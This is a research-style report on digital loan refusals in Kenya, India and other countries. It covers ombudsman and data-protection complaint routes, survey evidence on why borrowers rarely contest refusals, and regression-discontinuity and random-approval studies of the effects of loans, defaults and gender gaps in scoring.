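A borrower in India has 90 days to go to the ombudsman once the lender has given an unsatisfactory reply to a complaint or let 30 days pass without replying. The current scheme, which the Reserve Bank of India (2026) brought into force on 1 July 2026, has no fee and no strict rules of evidence. The borrower can file online, by email or by post, and someone other than a lawyer may represent her.

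The lender has 15 days to respond, though the ombudsman can extend this. The ombudsman first tries to settle the dispute and may bring both sides together in person or online. If that fails, the ombudsman can order the lender to meet its obligations. The ombudsman can also award up to ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) for losses, and up to ₹3 lakh for the complainant's time, expenses and distress. The complainant has 30 days to accept the award, and the lender then has 30 days to comply or appeal to a senior official of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank.

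If the lender uses all the time it has, the borrower waits 75 days from her first complaint, even if the ombudsman decides on the day the lender responds and she accepts at once. The scheme sets no deadline for the ombudsman's decision, so the wait can be longer. An Indian lender has more reason to answer than a Kenyan one, because if it doesn't, the ombudsman can decide without it and it can't appeal the award.

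The scheme defines a customer as anyone who uses a service or applies for one, so refused applicants can complain. But it excludes "matters related to commercial judgment or decision" of a lender, which plainly include whether to lend to someone, and the RBI's staff must reject excluded complaints without examining them further.

An applicant's wording of her complaint therefore matters. "The bank refused me a loan" would probably fail, but "The bank didn't give me its reasons, as the RBI requires" has a much better chance, because the scheme covers failures to provide a service that the lender owes its customers. A finance company doesn't owe her reasons, but she could complain that nobody senior heard her dispute. In either case the ombudsman could order the lender to do what it failed to do, but probably not to make the loan.

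The scheme covers a finance company that takes no deposits only if it deals with customers and has assets of at least ₹100 crore (₹1 billion). Customers of smaller companies can try the Reserve Bank of India's Consumer Education and Protection Cells, which the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists as part of the same complaints system.

Since January 2026, the RBI has also required credit bureaus and the finance companies it designates to appoint an internal ombudsman. According to *RBI Issues New Internal Ombudsman Rules* (Sharma, 2026), this senior, independent official reviews certain complaints before the company finally rejects them. That could give some borrowers a proper human review without going to an outside body, if the complaints covered include disputes about loan refusals.

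In Pakistan, a borrower whose finance company doesn't settle her complaint can take it to the Securities and Exchange Commission of Pakistan (SECP), but the SECP's digital lending rules don't give applicants who are refused a loan the right to a new decision.

### No known order to reconsider a refusal

None of the about twenty Kenyan determinations checked on complaints against lenders ordered a lender to explain a refusal, have a person review it or score the applicant again. An example could still exist, because these are a small part of the 357 determinations issued by January 2026, and short summaries of some of them may leave out minor orders. The check did not cover orders by the RBI's ombudsman or Indian courts.

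The enforcement notice against Mulla Pride suggests that the ODPC was not looking for cases about automated decisions. The notice cited seven sections of the Data Protection Act, including the one on correcting data, but not section 35, which covers automated decisions. Yet some of the complaints involved false loan records, which can lead lenders to wrongly refuse a loan.

The closest case to a dispute over a lending decision is a complaint to the ODPC about Fin Kenya, a digital lender. According to MZIZI Africa, a customer declined an offer to top up his loan and later complained that the company had processed a loan in his name without his consent.

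Another case concerned information that lenders can use in scoring. Kiplimo Kiptui complained that Mulla Pride had looked at his salary details without permission, tracked his location and threatened him. MZIZI Africa's *Kiplimo Kiptui vs. Mulla Pride Limited T/A Ke Credit* reports that the commissioner ordered the company to pay him Sh1 million and delete his data. Deletion suits someone who wants nothing more to do with a lender, but it could harm an applicant who wants a loan, since it would also erase any good repayment history with that lender.

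Vellum's *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019* describes a draft bill that would amend Kenya's Act to list protection from automated decisions among the formal rights of data subjects. The bill would also let any person or organisation file a complaint, though Vellum warns that some complaints could be frivolous. This second change could matter more to refused applicants, because a consumer group could then challenge a scoring rule on behalf of everyone it affects.

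### Why complaints are mostly about debt collection

According to Business Daily, complaints to the ODPC are usually about poor handling of consent, unwanted messages, harassment of third parties and aggressive debt collection. A refused applicant may not know that anything went wrong, whereas someone who gets a threatening text has the evidence on her phone, with a date and a sender.

The breach is also easier to identify. If a lender messages a stranger about a customer's debt, it has to show a lawful basis for using that person's number, and if it doesn't respond, it loses. The ODPC can decide such a case without looking at the loan, but to decide whether a refusal was wrong, it would need the applicant's data, the model and the cut-off.

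Monetary compensation is a better remedy for harassment than for a refused loan. Owuor's award was more than ten times the average Kenyan digital loan. A refused applicant's loss is much harder to value, because she would have had to repay the loan and might have borrowed elsewhere. She usually needs a corrected record and a new decision. According to Kassait, the ODPC sets penalties by considering how many people a breach affected and whether the company is a repeat offender, so a single wrong refusal would rank low on both counts.

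### How unlicensed lenders weaken the system

CBK has licensed fewer than a third of the companies that have applied to it. *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders* (Kipkemoi, 2026) reports that, as of July, most of the other applicants had yet to submit the required documents, so CBK had not refused them all. The number of unlicensed applicants is not a count of illegal lenders, because some applicants may not be lending yet and some illegal lenders may never have applied. CBK asks the public to report unregulated lenders by email.

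In early 2023 Google removed nearly 500 loan apps from its Play store after requiring proof of a CBK licence, Innovation Village reports. The removals keep new customers away but do not cancel existing loans. A borrower whose lender's app is removed may still get demands for payment, with no obvious place to send a dispute.

CBK can threaten a licensed lender with the loss of its licence, but not an unlicensed one. Rules that CBK released in August 2025 would have required lenders to obtain a clearance certificate from the ODPC. If the final version kept this requirement, a licensed company that ignored an order like Owuor's could risk its licence. The requirement would not affect unlicensed competitors, which also avoid the cost of handling complaints and keeping proper records. Mutiso argues that licensed lenders want higher standards because these protect them from competition, but they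 do so only if someone keeps unlicensed lenders out of the market.

Pursuing unlicensed companies also takes staff time that regulators could spend checking the scoring models of licensed ones. Juma and Faturoti, in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, attribute inconsistent enforcement across Africa to limited capacity, fragmented regulation and low public awareness. Mutiso's association planned to launch a portal by June 2026 where lenders and the regulator could see the same complaints. The portal would make complaints about licensed members easier to track, but a company outside the association would have no reason to join.

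The focus on rogue apps has also shaped the law. Weitzberg argues in *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks and structural power* that Kenya's 2021 law on digital lenders had limited effect because it applied almost exclusively to previously unregulated companies. The big lenders that work through phone menus were already under CBK's banking supervision, so the law gave customers refused by M-Shwari no new complaint procedure.

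## How borrowers respond to refusals and mistreatment

Regulators' files contain almost no disputes over loan refusals, but borrowers do see refusals as a problem. The *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey* (2021), by Blackmon, Mazer and Warren of Innovations for Poverty Action, covers 793 people who used mobile money, mobile banking or mobile loans. Interviewers reached them by calling random phone numbers in September and October 2020. Of those who had ever taken a mobile loan, 23 percent said a lender had refused them a new one since January. Asked about the largest problem they had ever had with digital finance, 22 percent of those who named one chose a refusal, second only to sending money to the wrong number, at 40 percent.

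Across all these problems, 61 percent of people had tried to resolve their largest one, and 48 percent of those who tried had succeeded. Almost half blamed themselves. This self-blame is weak evidence about refusals, because the largest group had typed a wrong number and had good reason to blame themselves.

In a similar phone survey, *Uganda Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey* (2021), Bird and Mazer found that 10 percent of loan users had been refused a loan that year. Ugandans most often blamed the mobile-money provider for their largest problem, yet only 39 percent did anything about it, so blaming the company isn't enough to make people complain. Borrowers who reported a refusal trusted phone companies less than others did, but there were only about 20 such borrowers.

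IPA went back in 2025 and interviewed people in markets. Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues questioned 1,000 users of digital finance in Nairobi, Mombasa and two rural counties for *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (2025), and another 1,001 for *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (2025). Half of each sample lived in cities, compared with a quarter or less of users nationally, so the percentages don't represent either country as a whole.

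| | Kenya | Uganda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowers whom debt collectors had harassed | 33% | 22% |
| Sought redress, among people who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service | 43% | 27% |
| Satisfied with the outcome, among those who sought redress | 68% | 61% |
| Recovered some or all of their money, among those who sought redress and had lost some | 41% | 20% |
| Fully trusted mobile loan providers | 36% | 25% |

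The redress figures cover every kind of digital finance. Many people wanted to recover money they had sent to the wrong number, and a phone company can trace a transfer. A refused loan applicant has no transfer to trace, so her chances of redress are probably worse than these figures suggest.

Men seem to complain more than women. According to IPA's *Analyzing Consumer Financial Complaints in Uganda*, men submitted 65 percent of complaints and women 22 percent. This may be partly because men use these services more.

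### Gratitude and self-blame in India

The best source on why people stay silent is *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It draws on interviews with 29 people in India on low and middle incomes, mostly from Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used loan apps run for finance companies. The interviews took place by phone or video in four languages and lasted 55 minutes on average. All the participants had lost income in the pandemic, and lenders had refused loans to some of them.

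People who got loans were delighted that the money came within minutes, with no guarantor or visit from a loan officer, and that the neighbours didn't find out. Participants felt that they owed the lender more than the money, and several compared the app to a friend. Several admitted clicking "I agree" without trying to understand the terms, and participants didn't expect to negotiate them. Some apps deducted 20 to 25 percent of the loan in fees before paying it out, and one woman called this perfectly fine given the advantages.

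Many participants saw handing over phone data as proof of honesty. One argued that only someone who meant to cheat would be afraid to share it. A woman who worried about hackers decided to go ahead because she saw pledging her information for this loan as similar to pledging gold for a gold loan.

A refusal made people doubt themselves. One woman was sure she was creditworthy and concluded she must have made a typing mistake. Another participant felt that "this gate had closed for me" and that asking for money on apps was no longer appropriate. People with such experiences felt ashamed and were less likely to tell friends or ask for help.

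Ramesh and colleagues conclude that publishing more information about an algorithm achieves little if the people it affects don't think they are entitled to question the lender. Their sample may overstate how grateful borrowers are, since several participants were eager to thank the loan companies in the interview. The researchers also acknowledge that the first author's caste and class may have influenced participants' answers.

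### Uneasy borrowers in Kenya

Kenyan borrowers were much less grateful. In July 2021, Munyendo, Acar and Aviv interviewed 20 people who had used loan apps for *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*. Seventeen had a university degree and most were under 30. Participants had to have obtained at least one loan, so the study leaves out people whom every lender had refused.

A majority of the participants complained about high interest, and almost all were worried that the apps could read their contacts. Half were uncomfortable granting all the access the apps requested but would do it to get the loan, and one expected to be refused otherwise. The interviews contradict the view of Tala's founder, who had taken customers' willingness to grant access as a sign that they had no privacy concerns.

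Most participants didn't know how lenders calculated their scores. A majority thought the score built up as they borrowed and repaid, which is roughly right for existing customers but doesn't help a first-time applicant understand a refusal. One participant wanted Kenya to have data protection rules like Europe's, and said, "I don't know who controls issues of data privacy in Kenya". Kenya's Data Protection Act had been in force for 20 months by then. Few vegetable sellers are likely to know about section 35 if people in this well-educated group hadn't heard of the Act.

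### Getting around a refusal

The easiest response to a refusal is to try another app. In the 2025 surveys of Kenya and Uganda, one in three mobile loan users in each country had more than one active loan. Another lender may have a lower cut-off, but it may also see the same false credit bureau entry.

Some people borrow from one lender to repay another. A participant in Munyendo and colleagues' study described an endless cycle of such borrowing, and one of the Indian borrowers had loans from four apps at once. Repaying other debt doesn't seem to be the main reason for borrowing, since only 5 percent of mobile loan users in the 2025 Kenyan survey had used their latest loan that way.

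Other borrowers change the phone number the lender sees. In Uganda, Daily Monitor (2026) reports that borrowers abandon SIM cards or use relatives' lines, and describes a motorcycle taxi rider in Mbarara with debts on six SIM cards. IPA found that 36 percent of the Ugandans it questioned in 2025 used a SIM card registered to someone else, compared with 10 percent of the Kenyans. Most people using such cards probably had reasons unrelated to loans, but their phone records may appear to belong to the registered owner. A user who wants the phone company to correct those records may first have to persuade the owner to ask.

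Relatives' phones also let people get around a rule they suspect is unfair. One Indian woman guessed that lenders offered men higher limits, so she borrowed through her husband's phone and advised a friend to do the same. If she was right, this got her a higher limit, but each loan she repaid went on his record and left hers empty. In Uganda, however, 3 percent of respondents in 2025 said a spouse or other household decision maker had taken out a loan in their name without permission. A woman who is refused a loan because her husband did this would have to accuse him to get her record corrected.

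Borrowers also try to raise their scores by changing the data lenders see. *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (Donovan and Park, 2019) describes Kenya's loan apps at a time when lenders talked openly about the habits they looked for. According to THISDAY's longer reprint, Tala's chief executive reported that people whose contacts had both a first and a second name were more likely to repay. Borrowers could easily edit their contacts, but this would no longer help because Google now bars loan apps from reading them. An Indian participant with dark skin talked about lightening their face with a photo-editing app in case the lender's face recognition treated dark skin differently. Without a stated reason for the lender's decision, none of these people could tell whether such changes had worked.

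Asking relatives for money is the older alternative to app loans, and respondents to the 2025 Kenyan survey borrowed from people they knew about as often as from online lenders. Many of the Indian participants had turned to apps to avoid asking relatives. When one woman asked relatives for help with school fees, they suggested moving her child to a free public school, which she found humiliating.

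Any of these methods may get the borrower some cash, but the wrong record or unfair rule stays in place and the lender never learns that anything went wrong.

### Collection and shame

In the 2025 surveys, lenders harassed borrowers who fell behind mostly through calls and texts. In Kenya, women reported legal action, public shaming and physical intimidation more often than men did. The Kenyan survey took place about two years after Google barred loan apps from reading contacts and three years after Kenya began licensing lenders, so neither measure had ended the harassment.

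One Kenyan participant in the study by Munyendo and colleagues said a lender had phoned their father-in-law about a Sh6,000 loan and sent him countless messages, and the participant apologised to him. Another said an app had threatened to take the money from people on the borrower's contact list who had never agreed to guarantee the loan. In India, Ramesh and colleagues found that lenders searched contact lists for words suggesting close relatives and sometimes picked the wrong people.

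A Nairobi resident told Donovan and Park that lending apps "give you money gently, and then they come for your neck." At least one lender had put public shaming in its terms. CGAP's *Time to Take Data Privacy Concerns Seriously in Digital Lending*, written before Kenya had a data protection law, describes an app called Kopa Leo that warned it would publish defaulters' names on its platform and their social media pages after seven days' notice.

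The worst harm linked to these lenders is suicide. One man in the Indian study said that a lender had sent his photo and the details of his debt to his friends and family. He lost friends and his job, told nobody how upset he was, and attempted suicide. Ramesh and colleagues, drawing on press reporting, link many deaths by suicide to predatory loan platforms that operated with little attention from the Reserve Bank of India until December 2020. *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (2024) also cites suicides among Indian loan-app users, and an analysis of app-store reviews that found similar privacy concerns in many countries. Neither paper gives a number of deaths. Debt, lost work and harassment often occur together, so it would be hard to say how many deaths harassment caused.

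Fear and shame must keep some people from complaining, as they kept that man from telling his friends. But regulators hear far more about harassment than about refusals, so fear can't be the main reason for the silence about refusals. However, people who have already been publicly shamed have less to lose by complaining. Borrowers who still owe money and want something changed, such as a reduced credit limit, have the most reason to stay quiet, because they know the lender may have their relatives' phone numbers. A first-time applicant who owes nothing has less to fear, unless she has already given the app her data.

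### Why so few contest a refusal

Suppose a lender refuses a woman because it has counted someone else's debt as hers. Before she contests the decision, she has to suspect a mistake, believe she is entitled to object, know where to go, and decide it's worth the trouble. Most people probably stop at one of these steps.

Telling a refused borrower that software made the decision would help in Kenya, because the notice triggers her right to a review, but it might not make her suspicious of the refusal. One Indian borrower praised the loan app because it "does not see caste or religion or skin color". To someone who has experienced discrimination from people, an automated refusal may look more trustworthy than a loan officer's. So the notice would also have to tell her that software makes mistakes and that a person can check the result.

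A specific reason would help more. The Indian woman who blamed her typing would have stopped doing so if the lender had told her about an unpaid loan she didn't recognise. Reasons could also help people who know little about credit records. Most borrowers in the 2025 Kenyan survey did not name a credit bureau listing as a possible consequence of default, so they wouldn't think to check their file after a refusal. But a reason such as "your income is too low" could strengthen an applicant's feeling that she should never have asked. In some cases the reason would be correct, and she would be right to give up.

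Even if every customer were told how to complain, most probably would not, at least about small overcharges. The United Nations Capital Development Fund's *Navigating the pitfalls* reports that Ugandan customers are often unaware of complaint procedures or find them too slow and complicated. In the 2025 Ugandan survey, among people whom a mobile-money agent had overcharged, 53 percent thought the provider should compensate them, 18 percent would have known how to seek formal redress, and 4 percent did so. At most, then, about 22 percent of those who knew how to seek redress did so.

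Cost explains much of the remaining reluctance to complain. In the 2025 Kenyan survey, 36 percent of people who sought redress spent money on it, for example on airtime or travel, and they spent an average of $3.09, or about Sh400. Suppose a loan is worth 20 percent more to the borrower than it costs her to repay. She would gain Sh200 from a Sh1,000 loan, so a Sh400 complaint would leave her worse off even if she were certain to win. She would gain about Sh3,270 from an average Kenyan digital loan of Sh16,341, so the complaint would be worth making if her chance of success were better than one in eight.

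A free appeal inside the app or phone menu would remove that cost, which is the strongest argument for easier appeals, but it wouldn't remove the delay. Someone who needs school fees by Friday will choose an app that might pay in five minutes over an appeal that might succeed in two weeks. A false record can also prevent her from getting any later loan, which makes a complaint worth much more than calculated, but she can't take that into account unless the lender tells her about the record.

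People also pursue money they have lost more readily than money they never received. In the 2020 Kenyan survey, 88 percent of those who had lost money took some action. The lost money was theirs, whereas a lender is generally free to refuse a loan. But borrowers do have a right to a correct record. Lenders could make that clear by asking "Is this information right?" under each reason for a refusal, instead of inviting people to appeal.

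Borrowers' dependence on the next loan is harder to deal with. In Kenya in 2025, 17 percent of mobile loan users said they had chosen their provider because they had no other options. A customer hoping for a higher limit may worry that a complaint will count against her, and when limits change every month, she could not show that it had. Lenders could promise not to use complaint data in scoring. An auditor could check this by reading the list of inputs, which is easier than determining the motive behind a single decision.

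Better reasons and easier appeals would do least for borrowers who don't complain because they feel grateful to the lender. Gratitude probably discourages disputes about limits and fees more than disputes about refusals, because a refused applicant has no reason to be grateful unless the lender has helped her before. In the Kenyan interviews, some people resented the apps and wanted stricter regulation but still didn't pursue a complaint. For most small refusals, the cost and delay of an appeal and the ease of applying to another lender seem enough on their own to explain why people don't appeal. Removing the cost would probably achieve less in India, where participants thought it wrong to question the lender at all.

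### Complaining together, or leaving it to inspectors

Ramesh and colleagues recommend online spaces where borrowers can compare experiences anonymously and pressure lenders together. They point to Protibadi, a platform against sexual harassment in Bangladesh, and Turkopticon, where people who do small online jobs review those who hire them. A woman who blames a loan refusal on her typing might reconsider if she read that 50 other customers of the same bank had received the same refusal.

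Complaining as a group also takes less of a regulator's time per person. If a lender's software misreads one bank's repayment messages and wrongly refuses 500 people, a regulator could spend 40 hours on the problem and use less than five minutes per person. The lender would also find it harder to punish any one of them. A regulator can investigate a faulty program from anonymous reports, but it can't correct a borrower's record without knowing who she is. People who have told nobody about a refusal are unlikely to join a group, so someone else, such as a consumer organisation, would have to find them.

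Inspections don't depend on borrowers complaining. Suppose 2 percent of a lender's refusals rest on a false record of an unpaid loan. An inspector who draws 200 refusals at random would expect about four such cases and has a 98 percent chance of drawing at least one, which is enough to show that the fault exists. The file alone would look normal, so she would have to check the records with the lender that supposedly made the loan or with the applicants.

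The regulator could then order the lender to find and rescore everyone the fault had affected. That would help people who never suspected a mistake, including those too ashamed to mention the refusal, but not people whose scores were misleading even though their data were correct.

Regulators could also test how lenders treat people who do object. IPA has used mystery shoppers, researchers who pose as customers, to check mobile-money agents in Uganda. Agents told the shoppers the fees aloud only 4 percent of the time and displayed no price list on 42 percent of visits, whereas customers questioned in markets had reported that only 27 percent of agents lacked a visible list. For loans, a regulator could recruit volunteers to apply with their own phones. Those who were refused would ask for the reasons, request their data and demand a review, and the regulator would record the lender's answers.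 Fifty applications per lender would show whether it responds to such requests, which complaint totals can't show when almost nobody complains.

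## What digital loans do to the households that get them

Easier appeals and closer inspections would lead lenders to approve more people, but the loans could help or harm them. A household wrongly refused a loan may go without a term at school or a course of medicine, or it may avoid a debt it could not repay.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

People often borrow because something has gone wrong, and lenders choose customers they expect to do well. Borrowers would therefore differ from non-borrowers even if the loans had no effect, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what the loans do to households.

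The cut-off offers a way around this. Someone who scores one point too low is almost the same as someone who scores just high enough, but only the second person gets an offer. If households just above the line fare differently from those just below it, the offer is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and usually estimate it with a formula like this:

Y = α + βD + γ₁(X − c) + γ₂(X − c)D + ε

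Y is the outcome, such as whether the household skipped a meal. X is the person's score, c is the cut-off, and D is 1 for people who qualify and 0 for people who don't. ε is everything else that affects the outcome. The two γ terms fit separate straight lines to people below and above the cut-off, to allow for people with higher scores tending to be better off anyway. β is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off, which measures the effect of qualifying.

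This method suits the question of what an appeal is worth, because a small correction or a payslip is most likely to change the result for someone close to the cut-off. The invented applicant's corrected estimate of 20 percent would be slightly below a 25 percent cut-off, so she would be approved. The method reveals little about people far from approval, and it fails if applicants can push their own scores past the cut-off.

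### M-Shwari in Kenya

Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) applied this method to M-Shwari in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*. The bank scored customers when they opened an account and told them only their loan limit, so they couldn't aim for the cut-off. The researchers sampled 6,000 people who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off, and interviewed 4,136 of them by phone nearly two years later. People on either side of the cut-off were similar in age, sex, airtime use and M-Pesa use, and equally likely to answer the survey.

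A refusal wasn't final, because customers below the cutoff could earn a credit limit by saving in their M-Shwari accounts. About 30 percent of those customers had borrowed within 18 months, compared with about 54 percent of those just above the cutoff. The study therefore compares immediate approval with an initial refusal, and the same comparison applies to someone deciding whether to appeal now or qualify later.

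The loans averaged only about Sh480, but they helped households cope with shocks. About nine in ten households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a theft or a lost job. Among those below the cut-off, 68 percent had given up some spending as a result. The share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those just above it.

That is the effect of qualifying, and many people who qualified never borrowed. If the whole benefit came from borrowing, dividing 6.3 by the 24-point difference in borrowing gives a reduction of about 26 points among people who borrowed because they qualified, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50 points. When the researchers looked only at people within about five points of the cut-off, the effect of qualifying was a little smaller and they could no longer distinguish it from chance.

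Households above the line were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to spend money on education. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a family that can borrow for medicine doesn't have to take the money from school costs. This is plausible, but after they adjusted for having tested many kinds of spending, the education result could easily have been chance.

The researchers found no change in savings, assets or total consumption. The loans did not replace borrowing from banks, savings groups or relatives, so they added to people's debt. The burden was small, with interest at about 1.2 percent of a year's household consumption among people with loans.

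M-Shwari accounted for 93 percent of the digital loans in the sample, but the market has since changed, and a customer it approves today may already owe money to several apps. Another small loan could still get her through an illness, but she would then have more repayments to make.

### Malawi's hidden late fees

The phone company Airtel Malawi offers Kutchova, a loan that works much like M-Shwari but costs more. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studies its relaunch in July 2019. A scoring firm rated about 590,000 customers who had not borrowed before, and about 44,000 of them passed. The partner bank set the cut-off according to how much money it had to lend, so customers just below it had not failed any fixed standard of creditworthiness.

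Most of those who qualified could borrow only 1,000 kwacha, about $1.40. In the nine months after the relaunch, 34 percent of people just above the cut-off took a loan. People just above the cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely than those just below it to be satisfied with their finances, against a base of 55 percent. The researchers found no clear effect on a broader index of financial security, on savings or on other borrowing. The typical emergency expense was $26, so a loan of $1.40 could hardly have made much difference.

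Late fees could, however, double or triple the price of a loan. A customer who borrowed 1,000 kwacha owed 1,100 after 15 days. If she was even slightly late, she owed 1,225, and after another 15 days, 1,325. Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5 percent, but the actual fee was 12.5 percent. Borrowers learned the real figure only from a text shortly before the due date, and the researchers only when they received the loan records.

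Borrowers repaid 38 percent of loans in full and on time, and 47 percent in full but late. About one in five of the loans that missed the deadline was repaid within a day. In those cases the borrower already had the money in her mobile-money account, and Airtel took it, along with the late fee, after the deadline. The people who paid the most in late fees tended to be younger and better educated, and were not the poorest. The researchers think they used the loans for convenience and gave little attention to the terms.

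Only 29 percent of borrowers could state the basic fee, and fewer than half knew there was a late fee. The same study tested short phone lessons that taught these terms. The researchers randomly assigned about 26,000 eligible customers to be offered a 15-minute lesson or to get only text messages, a short call without teaching, or nothing. The lessons slightly increased both borrowing and default.

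Of the customers offered the lesson, 42.5 percent borrowed over the next nine months, compared with 40.6 percent of those offered nothing. They were also more likely to have ever defaulted (21.3 percent against 19.7 percent). About 65 percent of those who took the lesson said Kutchova was cheaper than they had thought. The lesson repeated the false late fee of 2.5 percent from Airtel's terms, but the researchers doubt that this explains the result, because few customers had known of any late fee. The text messages alone had no measurable effect on what people knew.

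### Approving people the score had rejected

A stronger test is to ignore the score for some applicants. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with a Nigerian app lender in 2019 and 2020. The lender approved a random half of 46,937 new applicants whatever their score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual score cut-off to the other half. It also randomly varied the size of the first offer, from about $3 to $36.

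Some applicants whose scores were too low for a loan were approved anyway. About three months later, they reported clearly better well-being than similar applicants who had faced the cut-off. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because they had fewer symptoms of depression. This effect was larger than the average effect of cash grants worth far more than the loans. The researchers could rule out large effects, good or bad, on income, spending and the ability to cope with shocks. Offering a larger first loan didn't improve well-being.

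The trial has two weaknesses. The analysis covers only the 1,618 people who replied to a text and completed an interview, a small part of the total. When interviewers called, borrowers still had 46 percent of the money left to repay, so some of the relief may have come from having cash in hand. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reports the same contrast between the effects of getting a loan and getting a larger one.

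The Kenyan lender in Chen and colleagues' study, which The Star (2025) identifies as Tala, also approved some rejected applicants at random. It charged them an average of 15 percent for 27 days, or about 200 percent a year. Compared with applicants who were still refused, they reported monthly incomes 20.8 percent higher and were 23.5 percent more likely to have work. Data from their phones also showed larger transactions and more travel. This appears to be the best evidence that winning an appeal benefits applicants.

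The gains are probably overstated because the study could follow only people who applied again. This left defaulters out of the approved group, while the refused group had no loans to default on. The researchers matched the two groups on scores and dates. They also found similar results for transactions and travel using data that the app collected without a new application, but those data exclude anyone who deleted the app.

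Kang, one of the researchers, suggested in The Star that lenders' cut-offs may be too conservative, but a sample without defaulters can't show that. The M-Shwari and Nigerian studies, which didn't require people to reapply, found no rise in income or assets. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* likewise concludes that digital credit has had a limited impact on welfare.

No study of similar design seems to exist for phone loans in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, and the African results may not apply there. City Bank's loans through bKash launched at about a tenth of M-Shwari's annual price, so the cost of the loan could do much less harm to a Bangladeshi borrower.

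### Default, price and debt

Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a default rate on Kenyan digital loans as high as 40 percent. Other figures are far lower, partly because lenders and researchers count different things.

| Loans | What the figure counts | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tala | Loans still unpaid a year after the due date | 5% |
| M-Shwari, near the cut-off | First loans that borrowers defaulted on | 7% |
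| Nigerian app lender | Loans that borrowers defaulted on | 7% |
| Nigerian app lender | Borrowers who defaulted at least once | 23% |
| Kutchova, Malawi | Loans not repaid in full | 15% |
| Digital loans in Kenya | Highest figure cited, definition not given | 40% |

The two Nigerian figures describe the same people. The lender barred anyone who defaulted, so each borrower could default only once. Since 7 percent of loans and 23 percent of borrowers ended in default, borrowers took a little over three loans each on average. A lender can therefore truthfully report that 93 percent of its loans did not end in default even though nearly a quarter of its customers defaulted. The share of borrowers who default is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to borrow.

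An annual rate above 100 percent matters most for people who can't get out of debt. A Tala customer in the random-approval group who borrowed Sh3,675 once paid about Sh550 in interest, which may be a fair price for avoiding a worse loss. If she renewed the loan for a whole year, she would pay about Sh7,300 and still owe the Sh3,675. Surveys have found that one in three mobile loan users has several active loans, but they don't show how many of these users can't get out of debt. They also can't establish whether having several loans is a cause of hardship or a result of it.

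The trials probably understate the harm that negative credit bureau listings do to Kenyan borrowers who default. The Nigerian lender's main penalty for default was to refuse further loans, and Airtel Malawi threatened to report defaulters to credit bureaus but had not begun to do so by January 2023. In Kenya, M-Shwari reports borrowers after 120 days without payment. If a Kenyan lender overturned 100 refusals of people with a 25 percent chance of default, about 25 could end up with a negative listing that outlasts the loan by years. An average benefit across all 100 would not show the harm to those 25.

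Marketing can bring in borrowers who are less likely to repay. When Airtel advertised Kutchova to customers in July 2019, they took out more than 2,000 loans in a single day, compared with about 1,000 in a normal week. These borrowers repaid less often, and the lender got back less than it had lent them. *Improving Financial Inclusion through Digital Savings and Credit* (Bharadwaj and Suri 2020) studied an M-Shwari promotion in Kenya that rewarded customers for saving and repaying. The promotion led to a lasting increase in borrowing, but savings did not stay higher after it ended.

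### Who is refused

Airtel's relaunch also produced rare data on how loan approval differs between groups. An earlier version of the Malawi study, *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2021), reports that 1.73 percent of women with mobile-money accounts were eligible for a loan, compared with 2.18 percent of men, which made women about a fifth less likely to qualify. Women applying less often might explain the larger gap in Kenyan borrowing, but it can't explain this one, because the scoring firm rated customers without waiting for them to apply. People over 60 made up 6 percent of users but only 2 percent of those eligible.

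The figures don't prove that the score was unfair. Among eligible customers, women repaid nothing on 13 percent of their loans and men on 11 percent, but these are averages for people who passed. To find out whether the cut-off was stricter for women, a researcher would have to compare how often women and men who narrowly missed it would have repaid. Lenders such as Tala, which already approve some rejected applicants at random, could make this comparison at little extra cost.

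The score also worked less well for women. Near the cut-off, it predicted how much money the lender would make from customers of either sex, but further above the cut-off it was a weak predictor for women. The researchers understood that the scoring firm didn't know customers' sex, so it could not have checked for this difference. A firm that wanted to check would need better records than Airtel's, which matched the sex customers gave interviewers only 85 percent of the time.

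A good overall accuracy figure can hide such a failure. Suppose four in five of a lender's applicants are men, and men and women default equally often. The score ranks a defaulter and a repayer correctly 75 percent of the time if both are men, 70 percent if one is a woman, and 55 percent if both are. The overall AUC is a respectable 0.73, even though the score does little better than chance among women. Only 4 percent of the pairs consist of two women, so the AUC would fall by just 0.002 if the score ranked women against each other at random. A lender would notice only if it calculated the AUC separately for each group.

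The same applies to region, handset and income, and none of these studies seems to compare refusal rates by any of these. In the Nigerian sample, considerable selection happened before any scoring. Applicants needed a smartphone and a bank account, and 76 percent of those interviewed were men.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found no difference between men and women in the benefits of digital loans in Kenya, and Brailovskaya and colleagues found none in Malawi. So if a score wrongly refuses more women than men, each woman refused probably loses as much as a man would.

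### When an approval helps and when it harms

CGAP's *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (2026), which draws on 405 studies, examines which borrowers and loan designs lead to benefits rather than harm. For phone loans, the evidence favours approval when a household has had a shock, has no cheaper source of cash and can repay from money it expects soon. Chen and colleagues found some signs of larger gains among people without a credit bureau score and those borrowing for a business, though their problem with missing defaulters applies here too.

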